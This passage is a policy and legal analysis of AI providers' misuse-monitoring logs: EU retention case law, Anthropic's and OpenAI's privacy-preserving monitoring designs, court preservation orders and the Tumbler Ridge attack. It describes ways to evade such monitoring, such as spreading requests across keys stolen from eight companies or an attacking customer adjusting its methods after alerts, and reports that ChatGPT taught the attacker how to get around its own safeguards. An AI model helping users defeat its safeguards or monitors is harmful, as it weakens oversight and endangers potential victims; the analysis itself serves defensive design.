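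The principle also applies outside advertising. 5 Essex's *The Data Brief* explains that the CJEU drew on an earlier tax case, in which it had held that a controller may not collect personal data in a "generalised and indiscriminate manner". In that case, a Latvian tax authority wanted details of cars advertised for sale online, including the sellers' telephone numbers.

Preventing cyberattacks is a more important aim than targeting advertisements, so an AI provider can justify processing more personal data than Meta could. A 30-day limit also answers the objection to keeping data indefinitely. The objection to treating all types of data alike is harder to answer, because a full log stores a lawyer's draft, a teenager's question about sex and a request for a recipe in the same way.

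The provider has a stronger case if it justifies each need separately. It mostly needs times and totals, not text, to notice a stolen key, but it may need the text to recognise an attack planned over several weeks. It would then have to explain why it needs the text from every account, and why keeping it for a week is not enough.

Anthropic's published cases make it plausible that keeping some logs is necessary, but they don't show that the provider needs to keep everyone's text for 30 days. The best evidence would be a count of the cases the provider found only because it still had text more than a week old. Under the GDPR, the controller has to prove that the 30 days are necessary, so the lack of evidence counts against the provider.

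### The telephone records cases

The CJEU has dealt with storage of everyone's data most often in cases about telephone and internet companies, which concern location data and traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) contrasts general retention, which covers all or most communications data without distinction, with targeted retention, which has limits such as a period, a place or a group of people.

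| Judgment | What the CJEU decided |
| --- | --- |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Annulled an EU directive that made companies keep all traffic and location data for six months to two years to fight serious crime |
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | Ruled out national laws requiring general retention to fight crime, but allowed targeted retention against serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net I* (2020) | Allowed general retention against a genuine threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review; also allowed general retention of the internet addresses that communications come from, to fight serious crime |
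| *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024) | Allowed general retention of internet addresses to fight ordinary crime, if companies keep them strictly apart from data that could reveal a person's private life |

In the 2014 case, the CJEU objected that the directive covered people with no link to crime and made no exception for professional secrecy. A safety log of every user has both problems. Most users have done nothing suspicious, and the lawyer whose client describes a break-in may have a professional duty to keep what the client said secret.

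A pending Belgian case is the closest parallel, because it concerns data that telecom companies keep to combat fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises the opinion of Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice doesn't bind the judges. Szpunar would allow general retention of traffic and location data for these purposes, under strict conditions. Companies would have to keep different categories of data completely separate for the whole retention period, so that nobody could combine them to draw precise conclusions about someone's private life.

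Szpunar nevertheless considered the Belgian law incompatible with EU law. The Belgian law covered a very broad set of data without requiring this separation, and in some cases it let companies decide which data to keep and extend the retention period themselves.

AI providers would struggle to meet the condition about separation. Comparing conversations across weeks is useful because it combines details that reveal little on their own, and linking an attacker's eight accounts may also require payment details. A provider could store payment details apart from conversations and connect them only after an alert, but separation can't protect the text in the same way, because a single conversation may already reveal an illness or a divorce.

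Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, argue that Szpunar's approach would weaken privacy to make retention more practical. They work for the digital rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol, and an EDRi member is among those challenging the Belgian law. They correctly point out that the CJEU has always treated storing data as an interference with people's rights, whether or not anyone looks at it. Anthropic's rule that no employee can read stored conversations by default reduces the intrusion, but Anthropic still has to justify storing them.

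### Why the telephone cases are only a partial guide

In the telephone cases, a state made companies keep data they would otherwise have deleted, mainly for police use. The CJEU judged these laws under the ePrivacy Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. An AI provider that chooses to keep logs for its own monitoring applies the GDPR's legitimate interests test instead. Its customers can also sometimes choose another provider, whereas a national retention law covers every telephone company in the country.

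These differences favour the AI provider, but the content of its logs weakens its case. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the CJEU held that the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it did not let anyone learn what people had said. An agent's log records what users say. The 30-day period is much shorter than the directive's six months, but a month of conversations can reveal more about a person than a year of call times.

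The debate over telephone data includes a proposal similar to the crash recorder's trigger. Under a "quick freeze", a company preserves data only once there is a suspicion. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that Germany's previous government preferred this approach, while the current one has proposed storing everyone's internet addresses for three months. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warn that companies often delete traffic data before investigators ask for it. A quick freeze of agent logs would have the same weakness, because a provider can't preserve logs it has already deleted.

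### Customers who don't have to be logged

As an exception to its own rule, Anthropic temporarily offers eligible customers zero data retention when they use its Fable models in their internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend this option to their own business customers. If Anthropic can serve these organisations without keeping logs, it is fair to ask why it needs logs of everyone else.

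One answer is that these customers pose less risk. An insurance company whose staff use an agent to summarise claims is easier to hold responsible than someone who has just opened an account under a false name. Anthropic still checks the insurer's requests as they arrive and can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. The necessity test also requires treating customers differently according to risk, so exempting one group doesn't show that logs of another group are useless.

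This answer would be stronger if Anthropic had exempted customers because they were low-risk, but the company describes the arrangement mainly as a temporary solution for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make storage difficult. A bank's legal duties have little bearing on whether someone might steal its key, and the criminals in Anthropic's own cases stole keys from honest customers.

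The exemptions therefore weaken the claim that a provider needs the full text from every user, though they don't show that general retention is pointless. A provider could instead target its storage, for example by keeping 30 days of text from new or unverified accounts and only times and totals from customers it knows well. In the telephone debate, Estonia called targeted retention technically impractical. Targeting is easier for an AI provider, because it already knows how old an account is, whether it has verified the customer and which model the customer uses.

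Targeting would give less privacy to people who can't prove who they are or have good reasons not to. But the present arrangement already favours large organisations. Anthropic stored consumers' chats before the 30-day rule, including those with its less capable models. The argument that stronger models need more monitoring doesn't explain that storage, so Anthropic needs another reason for it.

### Health, politics and other sensitive data

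Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids the use of data that reveal someone's health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or trade union membership. Any use must fall under one of the exceptions listed in the article, which do not include legitimate interests. This restriction may be the most serious legal problem for logs of full conversations.

In Navaie's example, a user asks an agent to arrange a follow-up appointment with a doctor. The agent finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology". It also detects a clash with a "Union organizing meeting" and contacts its attendees to find another time. A log of this errand would contain health data and trade union data, some of it about people who have never used the agent.

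None of the usual exceptions fits well. The user can give explicit consent for the diabetes note, but not on behalf of the other people at the union meeting. A company may use sensitive data that a person has clearly made public, but the CJEU interpreted this exception narrowly in *Schrems*. It held that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation to personalise advertising. The exception for legal claims doesn't cover a claim that nobody has made or expects.

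In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. The ban can therefore cover a provider's entire log even if most of it is harmless.

A provider's best counterargument may come from *GC and Others* (2019), a case about search engines. The CJEU applied the ban on processing sensitive data to Google, but only within the limits of what a search engine is responsible for and able to do, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. A provider could argue that it also can't know what a conversation contains until something draws its attention to that conversation. An important weakness in this comparison is that a search engine points to pages others have published, whereas an AI provider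 chooses to store private conversations.

Legislators could settle the matter by law, much as Germany's parliament decided what automated cars must record. Article 9 allows sensitive data to be used for reasons of substantial public interest if a proportionate law provides for it. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI, subject to safeguards, but this is not yet law. However, if a law required AI providers to keep everyone's conversations, the telephone cases would apply much more directly, because the state would be ordering general retention.

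### When the provider becomes a controller

A provider that supplies an agent to a law firm can monitor for misuse and remain the firm's processor, as long as the firm has asked for the monitoring and decides its purpose. For example, the firm might instruct the provider to look for stolen passwords and report any findings to the firm's security staff.

The provider becomes a controller when it decides for itself why to monitor and settles essentials such as which data to use and for how long. Navaie notes that the EDPB looks at who actually makes these decisions, and that the same outside tool may be a processor for one request and a controller for the next. Under its 30-day rule, Anthropic chose the purpose and the period, and made storage the default condition for using the models. For that monitoring, Anthropic looks much more like a controller than a processor, even if it remains a processor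 when it answers the firm's questions.

GPT@EC is an example of an organisation stating both roles openly. The Commission is the EDPS's processor when it lets EDPS staff use the service, and a separate controller for the activities whose purposes it decides itself. As controller, it sets the retention periods for the security logs. Unlike companies, EU institutions such as the Commission can rely on their public tasks as a legal ground.

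After this change of role, the provider needs its own legal ground and its own exception for sensitive data, and it has to answer people who ask what it holds about them. The law firm also needs a legal ground, because it is now passing a client's account to another company for that company's purposes. If professional secrecy forbids the disclosure, the provider's legitimate interest in safety doesn't release the firm from its duty to the client.

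## Can misuse be found without the provider reading the logs?

A law firm's client secrets are safer if nobody at the AI provider can read the firm's logs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built systems for business customers that search for misuse across many requests without letting the provider's staff see the text. These systems could plausibly catch a thief who uses one company's stolen key for weeks. They are weaker against an attacker who spreads requests over several companies, or when the customer is the attacker. The logs still exist, usually in the customer's own storage.

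To see how the designs differ, suppose a thief steals an insurance company's API key and, over two weeks, asks a model about remote access, then about one brand of firewall, then about how intruders hide their traces. The insurer's own network staff might ask any one of these questions.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets eligible organisations use Anthropic's strongest models without Anthropic storing their conversations. EFS entered public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

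When the thief's last question arrives, a real-time check examines that question alone and lets it through. The question and the model's answer then go to storage in the insurer's cloud account, encrypted with the insurer's key. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of the insurer's traffic for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic's examples are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials.

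If the software recognises the pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The insurer's security team collects the alert from its storage or through an API. The team then opens its own log, finds that no employee asked those questions, and cancels the key, without anyone at Anthropic having read the conversation.

How the customer buys the model determines which company runs the software. For customers of Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the software, and the data stay in that company's environment.

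Anthropic lets customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys, and rule out human review by Anthropic, so customers need to check which of these they have turned on. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

Like the older zero data retention, EFS does not protect some features. Anthropic refuses new batches of requests under EFS, but an agent that searches a mailbox through Anthropic's connector for outside services may still leave data with the company.

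The system also changes what zero data retention means. Under the older arrangement, which Anthropic now calls "Legacy ZDR", the safety system didn't require anyone to store the conversation. Under EFS, the customer must store it, and Anthropic stores nothing. In *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, published before the launch, Popular AI (2026) distinguished between where a mandatory copy is kept and whether it exists. An insurer whose contracts restrict sharing data with other companies may care mainly about the location. The location matters less to someone whose illness is described in the log, because a readable copy exists either way.

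### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in August 2026 and planned to start introducing it in September, along with a technical white paper. OpenAI's developer documentation now refers to the white paper and describes PSP as an option for customers with zero data retention. Customers must set up storage they control and meet further technical requirements.

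If the thief had stolen the insurer's OpenAI key instead, the questions and answers would stay in the insurer's storage. Automated systems would compare them and flag a possible attack. The insurer would receive the full alert, but OpenAI would learn only its category and severity, for example "cyberattack, high". OpenAI says its staff can't see the content even after a flag. They can still use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. If the insurer wants to appeal or explain, it can share the relevant conversations.

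OpenAI therefore learns that something may be wrong, while Anthropic's announcement describes alerts that go to the customer. A week before Anthropic announced EFS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert (quoted in CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). With EFS, Anthropic has moved to a design that lets the customer keep both the case and the alert.

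OpenAI's existing exception for suspected child sexual abuse images still applies under PSP, so staff can review any image that the company's classifier flags. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material. The exception is narrow and has an obvious justification, but the classifier can make mistakes. It might flag a children's hospital's photograph of a patient's rash, for instance, and someone at OpenAI might then look at it.

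OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It can replace it with one of two arrangements:

- **Private Retention** keeps customer content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers, without human review unless the law requires it. For at least some services, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review.
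- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep and read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI may use it if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

In the August preview, OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own servers with encryption keys that only the customer would control. In its documentation entry for Private Retention, OpenAI promises encryption but doesn't say who holds the key. This matters because a company that can't decrypt the text it stores can't hand over a readable copy.

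| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who can read flagged text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 30-day default, bought directly | Anthropic's servers | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| EFS with customer storage and automated review | The customer's cloud account | The customer |
| PSP with zero data retention | Storage the customer controls | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's servers | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
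| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI's exception for suspected abuse images applies on top of these rules.

### The comparison with a car

OpenAI's signal resembles the driving score that the insurer receives in the EDPB's example. The customer keeps the conversation and can check an alert against it, whereas a driver can't check a score once the raw data are gone.

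However, a car can calculate the score without sending its readings anywhere. An AI model usually runs on the servers of its provider or a cloud company, so the text passes through those servers before it reaches the customer's storage. The customer depends on that company to delete its copy, and the promises General Motors broke were about data on a company's servers.

The two cases also differ in who controls the storage. A driver has some control over data kept on board the car. Under EFS or PSP, the customer is usually an employer, and the employee who typed the question doesn't hold the log or the key. A company that previously had zero data retention might not have stored its staff's prompts. Now it has a searchable record of them and software that reports suspicious behaviour. The AEPD warned that agent logs could lead to this kind of staff surveillance. Protecting a company's secrets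 from its AI provider in this way can therefore reduce its employees' privacy at work.

The employer can limit this by deleting the log as soon as it is no longer needed for monitoring, and by letting only a few security staff open it after an alert. The CNIL recommends similar limits when a rental firm holds a car's latest position in case of theft. The employer must also secure the storage. A configuration error exposed the Volkswagen group's driving data, and a similar error could expose logs in a customer's cloud account.

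### Checking what the software does

The monitoring software can still read everything the provider's staff can't. If someone changed its instructions, a program that looks for signs of a cyberattack could also record which companies a bank plans to buy. Pogorelec reports that under EFS only the automated monitoring systems may access conversations on the provider's side, and that nobody may use them to train models or classifiers. These limits are useful, but a customer can't confirm they're followed just by looking at its own storage.

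Gogia considers such systems entirely feasible and sees verification as the difficult part. One possible answer is confidential computing, which uses a processor that keeps a program and its data in a protected area that the computer's administrator can't read. Companies normally encrypt data while it is stored or sent, but a program has to decrypt the data in memory before working on it. Without the protected area, an administrator might be able to copy the decrypted data.

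The customer also needs to know which program is running in the protected area. This is the purpose of remote attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.
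4. If both are correct, the service releases the key that decrypts the logs.

If the provider changed the program to save a copy of every conversation, its fingerprint would no longer match and the program wouldn't get the key. The approval tests for the EU's emergency call system are a comparable safeguard.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Tetali argues that these methods can offer guarantees that are stronger and easier to audit than those of a policy alone. But Tetali calls this an open area of exploration and lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems.

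A provider may need to update its monitoring software the same day it learns of a new attack, and each update changes the software's fingerprint. Protection is delayed if every customer has to inspect the new version first, but customers who approve updates automatically are trusting the provider again.

A fingerprint shows only that the program is the approved one, so someone still has to examine what it does. The provider may not want to publish its detection rules, because attackers would study them. An independent auditor could examine the rules in confidence and publish the fingerprint of the version it approved, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

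The hardware can fail too. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from processors with these protections. The attack needs physical access to the server, which the company running the data centre has but outsiders rarely do.

Limiting what the program may send out helps, whatever happens inside it. If each alert has one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, only 100 messages are possible, so each carries less than seven bits of information. That is too little to contain a client's account of a break-in. Still, repeated alerts about biology from a drug company, for example, might suggest what it is working on.

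### Looking at groups of conversations

A provider can also study groups of conversations without having staff read each one. Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, was an early system of this kind. One model summarised each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then grouped similar summaries and discarded groups that came from too few people. A model titled the remaining groups, and another check screened them for private information. An analyst might see that several thousand conversations were about job applications, but not who was applying or where.

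In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts' similar prompts stood out when Clio grouped them. This is good evidence that a company can discover a pattern without first reading individual chats. But to close the accounts, someone has to trace the group back to them, which removes some of the privacy protection.

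Clio also needs stored conversations to summarise, so the provider must still keep logs. It relies on a model to leave out private details, so its privacy protection isn't mathematically guaranteed.

Differential privacy does offer such a guarantee by limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. The probability of any given result when a person's data are included can be at most *e*^ε times its probability when they are left out, and vice versa. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by at most about 11%. If it is 1, one can be up to 2.7 times the other.

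To achieve this, the system adds random error. For example, a provider might want to publish how many accounts asked about a certain software flaw. The standard method for a count adds noise whose typical size is 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the published number will be within 30 of the true one 95% of the time. An error of 30 is only 0.3% of a count of 10,000 accounts. But if the count covers only an attacker's eight accounts, the published number could be 38 or a meaningless −22.

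Repeated counts need more noise, because each one reveals a little more about the people in the data. If the provider publishes a count every day for 30 days and wants the total ε to stay at 0.1, the simplest method gives each day one-thirtieth of that amount. The likely error then grows from 30 accounts to about 900. More refined methods can reduce this error, but not enough to detect eight accounts.

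In 2025, researchers at Google published Urania, which applies differential privacy to the kind of analysis that Clio performs. A provider can use such a system to learn that a new kind of fraud is becoming common, and then build a detector for it. The system is a poor way to catch a particular attacker, because differential privacy is meant to hide whether any one person is in the data. Companies would still need something like EFS or PSP to catch individual attackers.

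### Attacks spread over several customers

If each company holds its own log, software can still link several accounts within one company, but linking accounts at different companies is harder.

If an alarm goes off whenever one company's key is used for 15 related requests in 30 days, an attacker who made 40 such requests over 60 days with the insurer's stolen key would set it off. The same attacker would set off no alarms by splitting the requests across keys stolen from eight companies, because each key would be used only five times.

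Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how EFS would handle this case. The problem is worse when customers use different cloud companies, because Amazon and Google each run the monitoring in their own environments. OpenAI might notice that several customers had similar alerts in the same week, since it receives the category and severity of each. But this helps only if each customer's log contained enough suspicious requests to produce an alert.

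The software could also report weaker signals to the provider, such as a daily count of slightly suspicious requests from each customer. In the example, the combined total over a 30-day window would reach 20, but the provider would still need network addresses or similar data to see that one attacker was responsible. The provider would also collect many such signals about innocent customers. This is less intrusive than storing their conversations, but the signals could still reveal, for instance, that a company has started testing its own security.

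Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information about what happened earlier. A provider can store a count, a score or a short description instead of the text, but it then has to decide in advance what to record, as the designers of crash recorders do.

### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if the customer is the victim of theft or has an employee who is misusing the model. If the customer is a company whose owners are planning an attack, an alert warns them that the software has detected their activity. They could then stop, move to another provider, or change their method until it no longer triggers alerts.

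OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it. It can also switch a customer to Safety Retention and read flagged conversations, but it promises to give written notice first. The notice is fair to honest customers, who may want to stop sending confidential material, but it also warns dishonest ones.

Anthropic has some protection against misuse outside EFS. For customers using its strongest models under the temporary zero-retention arrangement, it says its usage policy, real-time checks and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice that an account keeps triggering real-time checks even without the text. These measures help least when every request looks harmless on its own, which is the case that led Anthropic to require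 logs.

Checking customers before giving them access also helps. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the application form doesn't guarantee access. A large bank has a reputation to protect and regulators who supervise it, which a company formed last month may lack. But a trusted customer may sell a product built on the model to thousands of other people. If the provider relies on that customer to investigate alerts, it is also relying on the customer to act against its own paying users.

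A reasonable compromise would be to send the provider the category and severity of serious alerts under both systems, and to require the customer to report how it resolved them. If a customer received ten serious alerts and dismissed each within a minute, the provider would have grounds to investigate without having read any conversations.

### Appealing against a false alert

Because so few users are attackers, most alerts may be false even if the software is accurate. Under EFS, the customer's own staff handle these false alerts. If they know that a colleague was testing the company's firewall, for example, they can close the case without showing anyone else the conversation. But this can be a lot of work, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they now have to staff the alert queue. If a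 bank has 50,000 users and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them each month, its staff must clear 50 false alerts a month. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so they have to check the log to judge each alert.

When an employee is wrongly flagged, the employer receives the alert, decides whether it is justified, and may also decide whether the employee keeps the job. An outside reviewer at Anthropic would have been more intrusive but would have had less power over the employee.

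With PSP, OpenAI may restrict an account based on a category and a severity. OpenAI says the customer can investigate in its own systems and choose to share content in an appeal. A security company can appeal by showing its contract to test a client's network, but a law firm whose only evidence is a privileged conversation may have to choose between losing access to the model and revealing what zero data retention was supposed to protect.

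The companies could let an independent reviewer, bound to secrecy, examine the conversation inside the customer's systems and tell OpenAI only whether the alert was justified. This would cost more than an ordinary appeal, but few alerts should need it, because the customer could probably explain the activity behind most of them without quoting the text.

### Who is left out

Neither system protects people with ordinary consumer accounts. PSP doesn't cover the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT, and zero data retention never applied to them either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic designed EFS for organisations and keeps consumers' conversations under separate rules.

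Few people have a cloud storage account with their own encryption keys, and households don't employ anyone to investigate alerts. Alerting the user would also be pointless if the user were the attacker, and it is much easier to open a consumer account under a false name than to pass the checks for a business one.

Some protection is still possible despite these reasons. OpenAI's preview already included a design that keeps the content on OpenAI's servers but lets the customer control the key. Similarly, a user's phone could hold the key and let only the monitoring software use it, while OpenAI received the category and severity of any alert. Someone suspended by mistake could unlock the conversation for an appeal. Without a safe way to recover the key, a user who lost the phone might also lose old chats. OpenAI would also find it harder to investigate people who refused to unlock anything.

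Smaller businesses may be left out too, because they have to qualify for these arrangements, pay for the storage and have someone available to answer the alerts. A hospital group may be able to do all of this, but a patient who describes the same symptoms to a chatbot at home depends on the provider's ordinary rules about who may read the conversation.

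## What else are safety logs used for?

A provider's rules about who may read a conversation don't bind a court, and the provider can change them. AI conversations that companies stored for one purpose have later been used in lawsuits, police inquiries and model training, or have leaked. Most of the documented cases involve ordinary chat logs, not separate safety logs, but safety logs may contain the same text and be subject to the same demands.

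### The order to keep deleted chats

In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The news organisations wanted to search users' chats for answers that repeated their articles. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, so they feared that evidence was disappearing.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked whether the company could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that users and privacy laws required deletion, and didn't say whether it would set the chats aside without an order. That May, she ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion (Wang, 2025, *In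 re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

The order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users of ChatGPT and to API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). API logs that OpenAI usually deletes after 30 days, including those it keeps to detect abuse, no longer had a deletion date. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small, audited legal and security team could open it, only to meet legal obligations.

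District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may, but people also delete chats about illnesses and divorces, and the order covered those chats too.

One user asked the court to protect everyone whose deleted chats OpenAI now had to keep. Wang refused and denied that her order created a mass surveillance programme, according to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that police and private litigants would soon seek chat histories for all sorts of purposes, as they already do with search histories.

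OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the news organisations. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI must still keep data it held before that date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI describes the older material as a limited set from April to September 2025. It may therefore still hold a chat that a user in Ohio deleted in June of that year.

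A shorter retention period would have given only partial protection. OpenAI would have held less old data when the order arrived, but from then on it could not delete anything the order covered. The separate store limited who could read the chats, but not how long they were kept. Zero data retention protected customers fully, because OpenAI had nothing to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were also exempt, but only because the court excluded them.

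Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not have collected so much data or kept it longer than it needed. This criticism is fair for unnecessary logs but less fair for saved chats, since many users want to find their old conversations.

### Handing over 20 million chats

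The news organisations, which file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. They accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, but OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that, by the plaintiffs' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might show ChatGPT repeating articles.

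Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang had relied on three protections: reducing tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting what the parties could do with the data. Chats that contained none of the newspapers' work could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use.

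Stein did not require the news organisations to accept the less burdensome method OpenAI preferred. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company relying on legitimate interests must show that no less intrusive method would work. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) explains that Stein also gave less weight to users' privacy because they had voluntarily disclosed their chats to OpenAI. That reasoning would weaken protection for almost anything a person types into a chatbot.

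Removing identifying details proved difficult. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Removing more text from a conversation reveals less about its author but also leaves less to learn from it.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that these conversations were already anonymous and had only recently come to light. The parties still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy.

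OpenAI's retention policy lets it keep de-identified chats even after a user deletes the originals. These copies can be useful for research, but the March order shows that a court may demand them too. A separate store therefore limits the company's own use of the data but is only a weak defence against a lawsuit.

The news organisations made a serious complaint of their own in July 2026, when they asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that it had deleted billions of chats after the Times sued and had gone on deleting some after Wang's order. They say these deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample. OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations had mischaracterised events and routine legal practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Whoever is right,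 a company shouldn't be able to defeat a claim by deleting the evidence and citing privacy as the reason.

A narrower order could have served both sides better. For example, the court could have required OpenAI to preserve a random sample of deleted chats from the start, remove identifying details from it and delete the rest on schedule. The news organisations could then have tested whether deleted chats contained more infringement than saved ones, without OpenAI having to keep almost every user's deleted chats.

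### Police requests and the Tumbler Ridge attack

Police can obtain logs with a warrant. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant asking OpenAI to identify who wrote particular prompts. The prompts were two harmless ChatGPT requests that a suspect in a child abuse investigation had mentioned to an undercover agent. Finding one person from a prompt can require the provider to search many people's chats.

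Providers also report users on their own initiative. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that its reviewers might tell police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By then, it had decided not to alert police in a case that later became notorious.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Human reviewers considered whether to tell the police, but the company found no "credible and imminent planning" and only banned the account, OpenAI's head of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that there were about a dozen reviewers and that some of them wanted to contact the police.

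In February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound. 1News (2026) reports that OpenAI then gave the police information about the account. After the attacker's name became public, the company found a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a report. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account to the police if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of its automated thresholds and better detection of people who return after a ban.

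In June 2026, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police.

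Pressure grew when an American journalist revealed some of the attacker's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. The province's attorney general then asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026), it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one.

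This case is a strong argument for monitoring and for reporting serious threats, because a call to the police in June 2025 might have saved lives. It is a weaker argument for longer storage, because OpenAI already had the chats, its software had flagged them and its staff had read them. The company failed to act on what it knew, and a 30-day log of every other user would not have changed that. Keeping the flagged records was of some use later, since OpenAI could still tell investigators about the account more than seven months after banning it.

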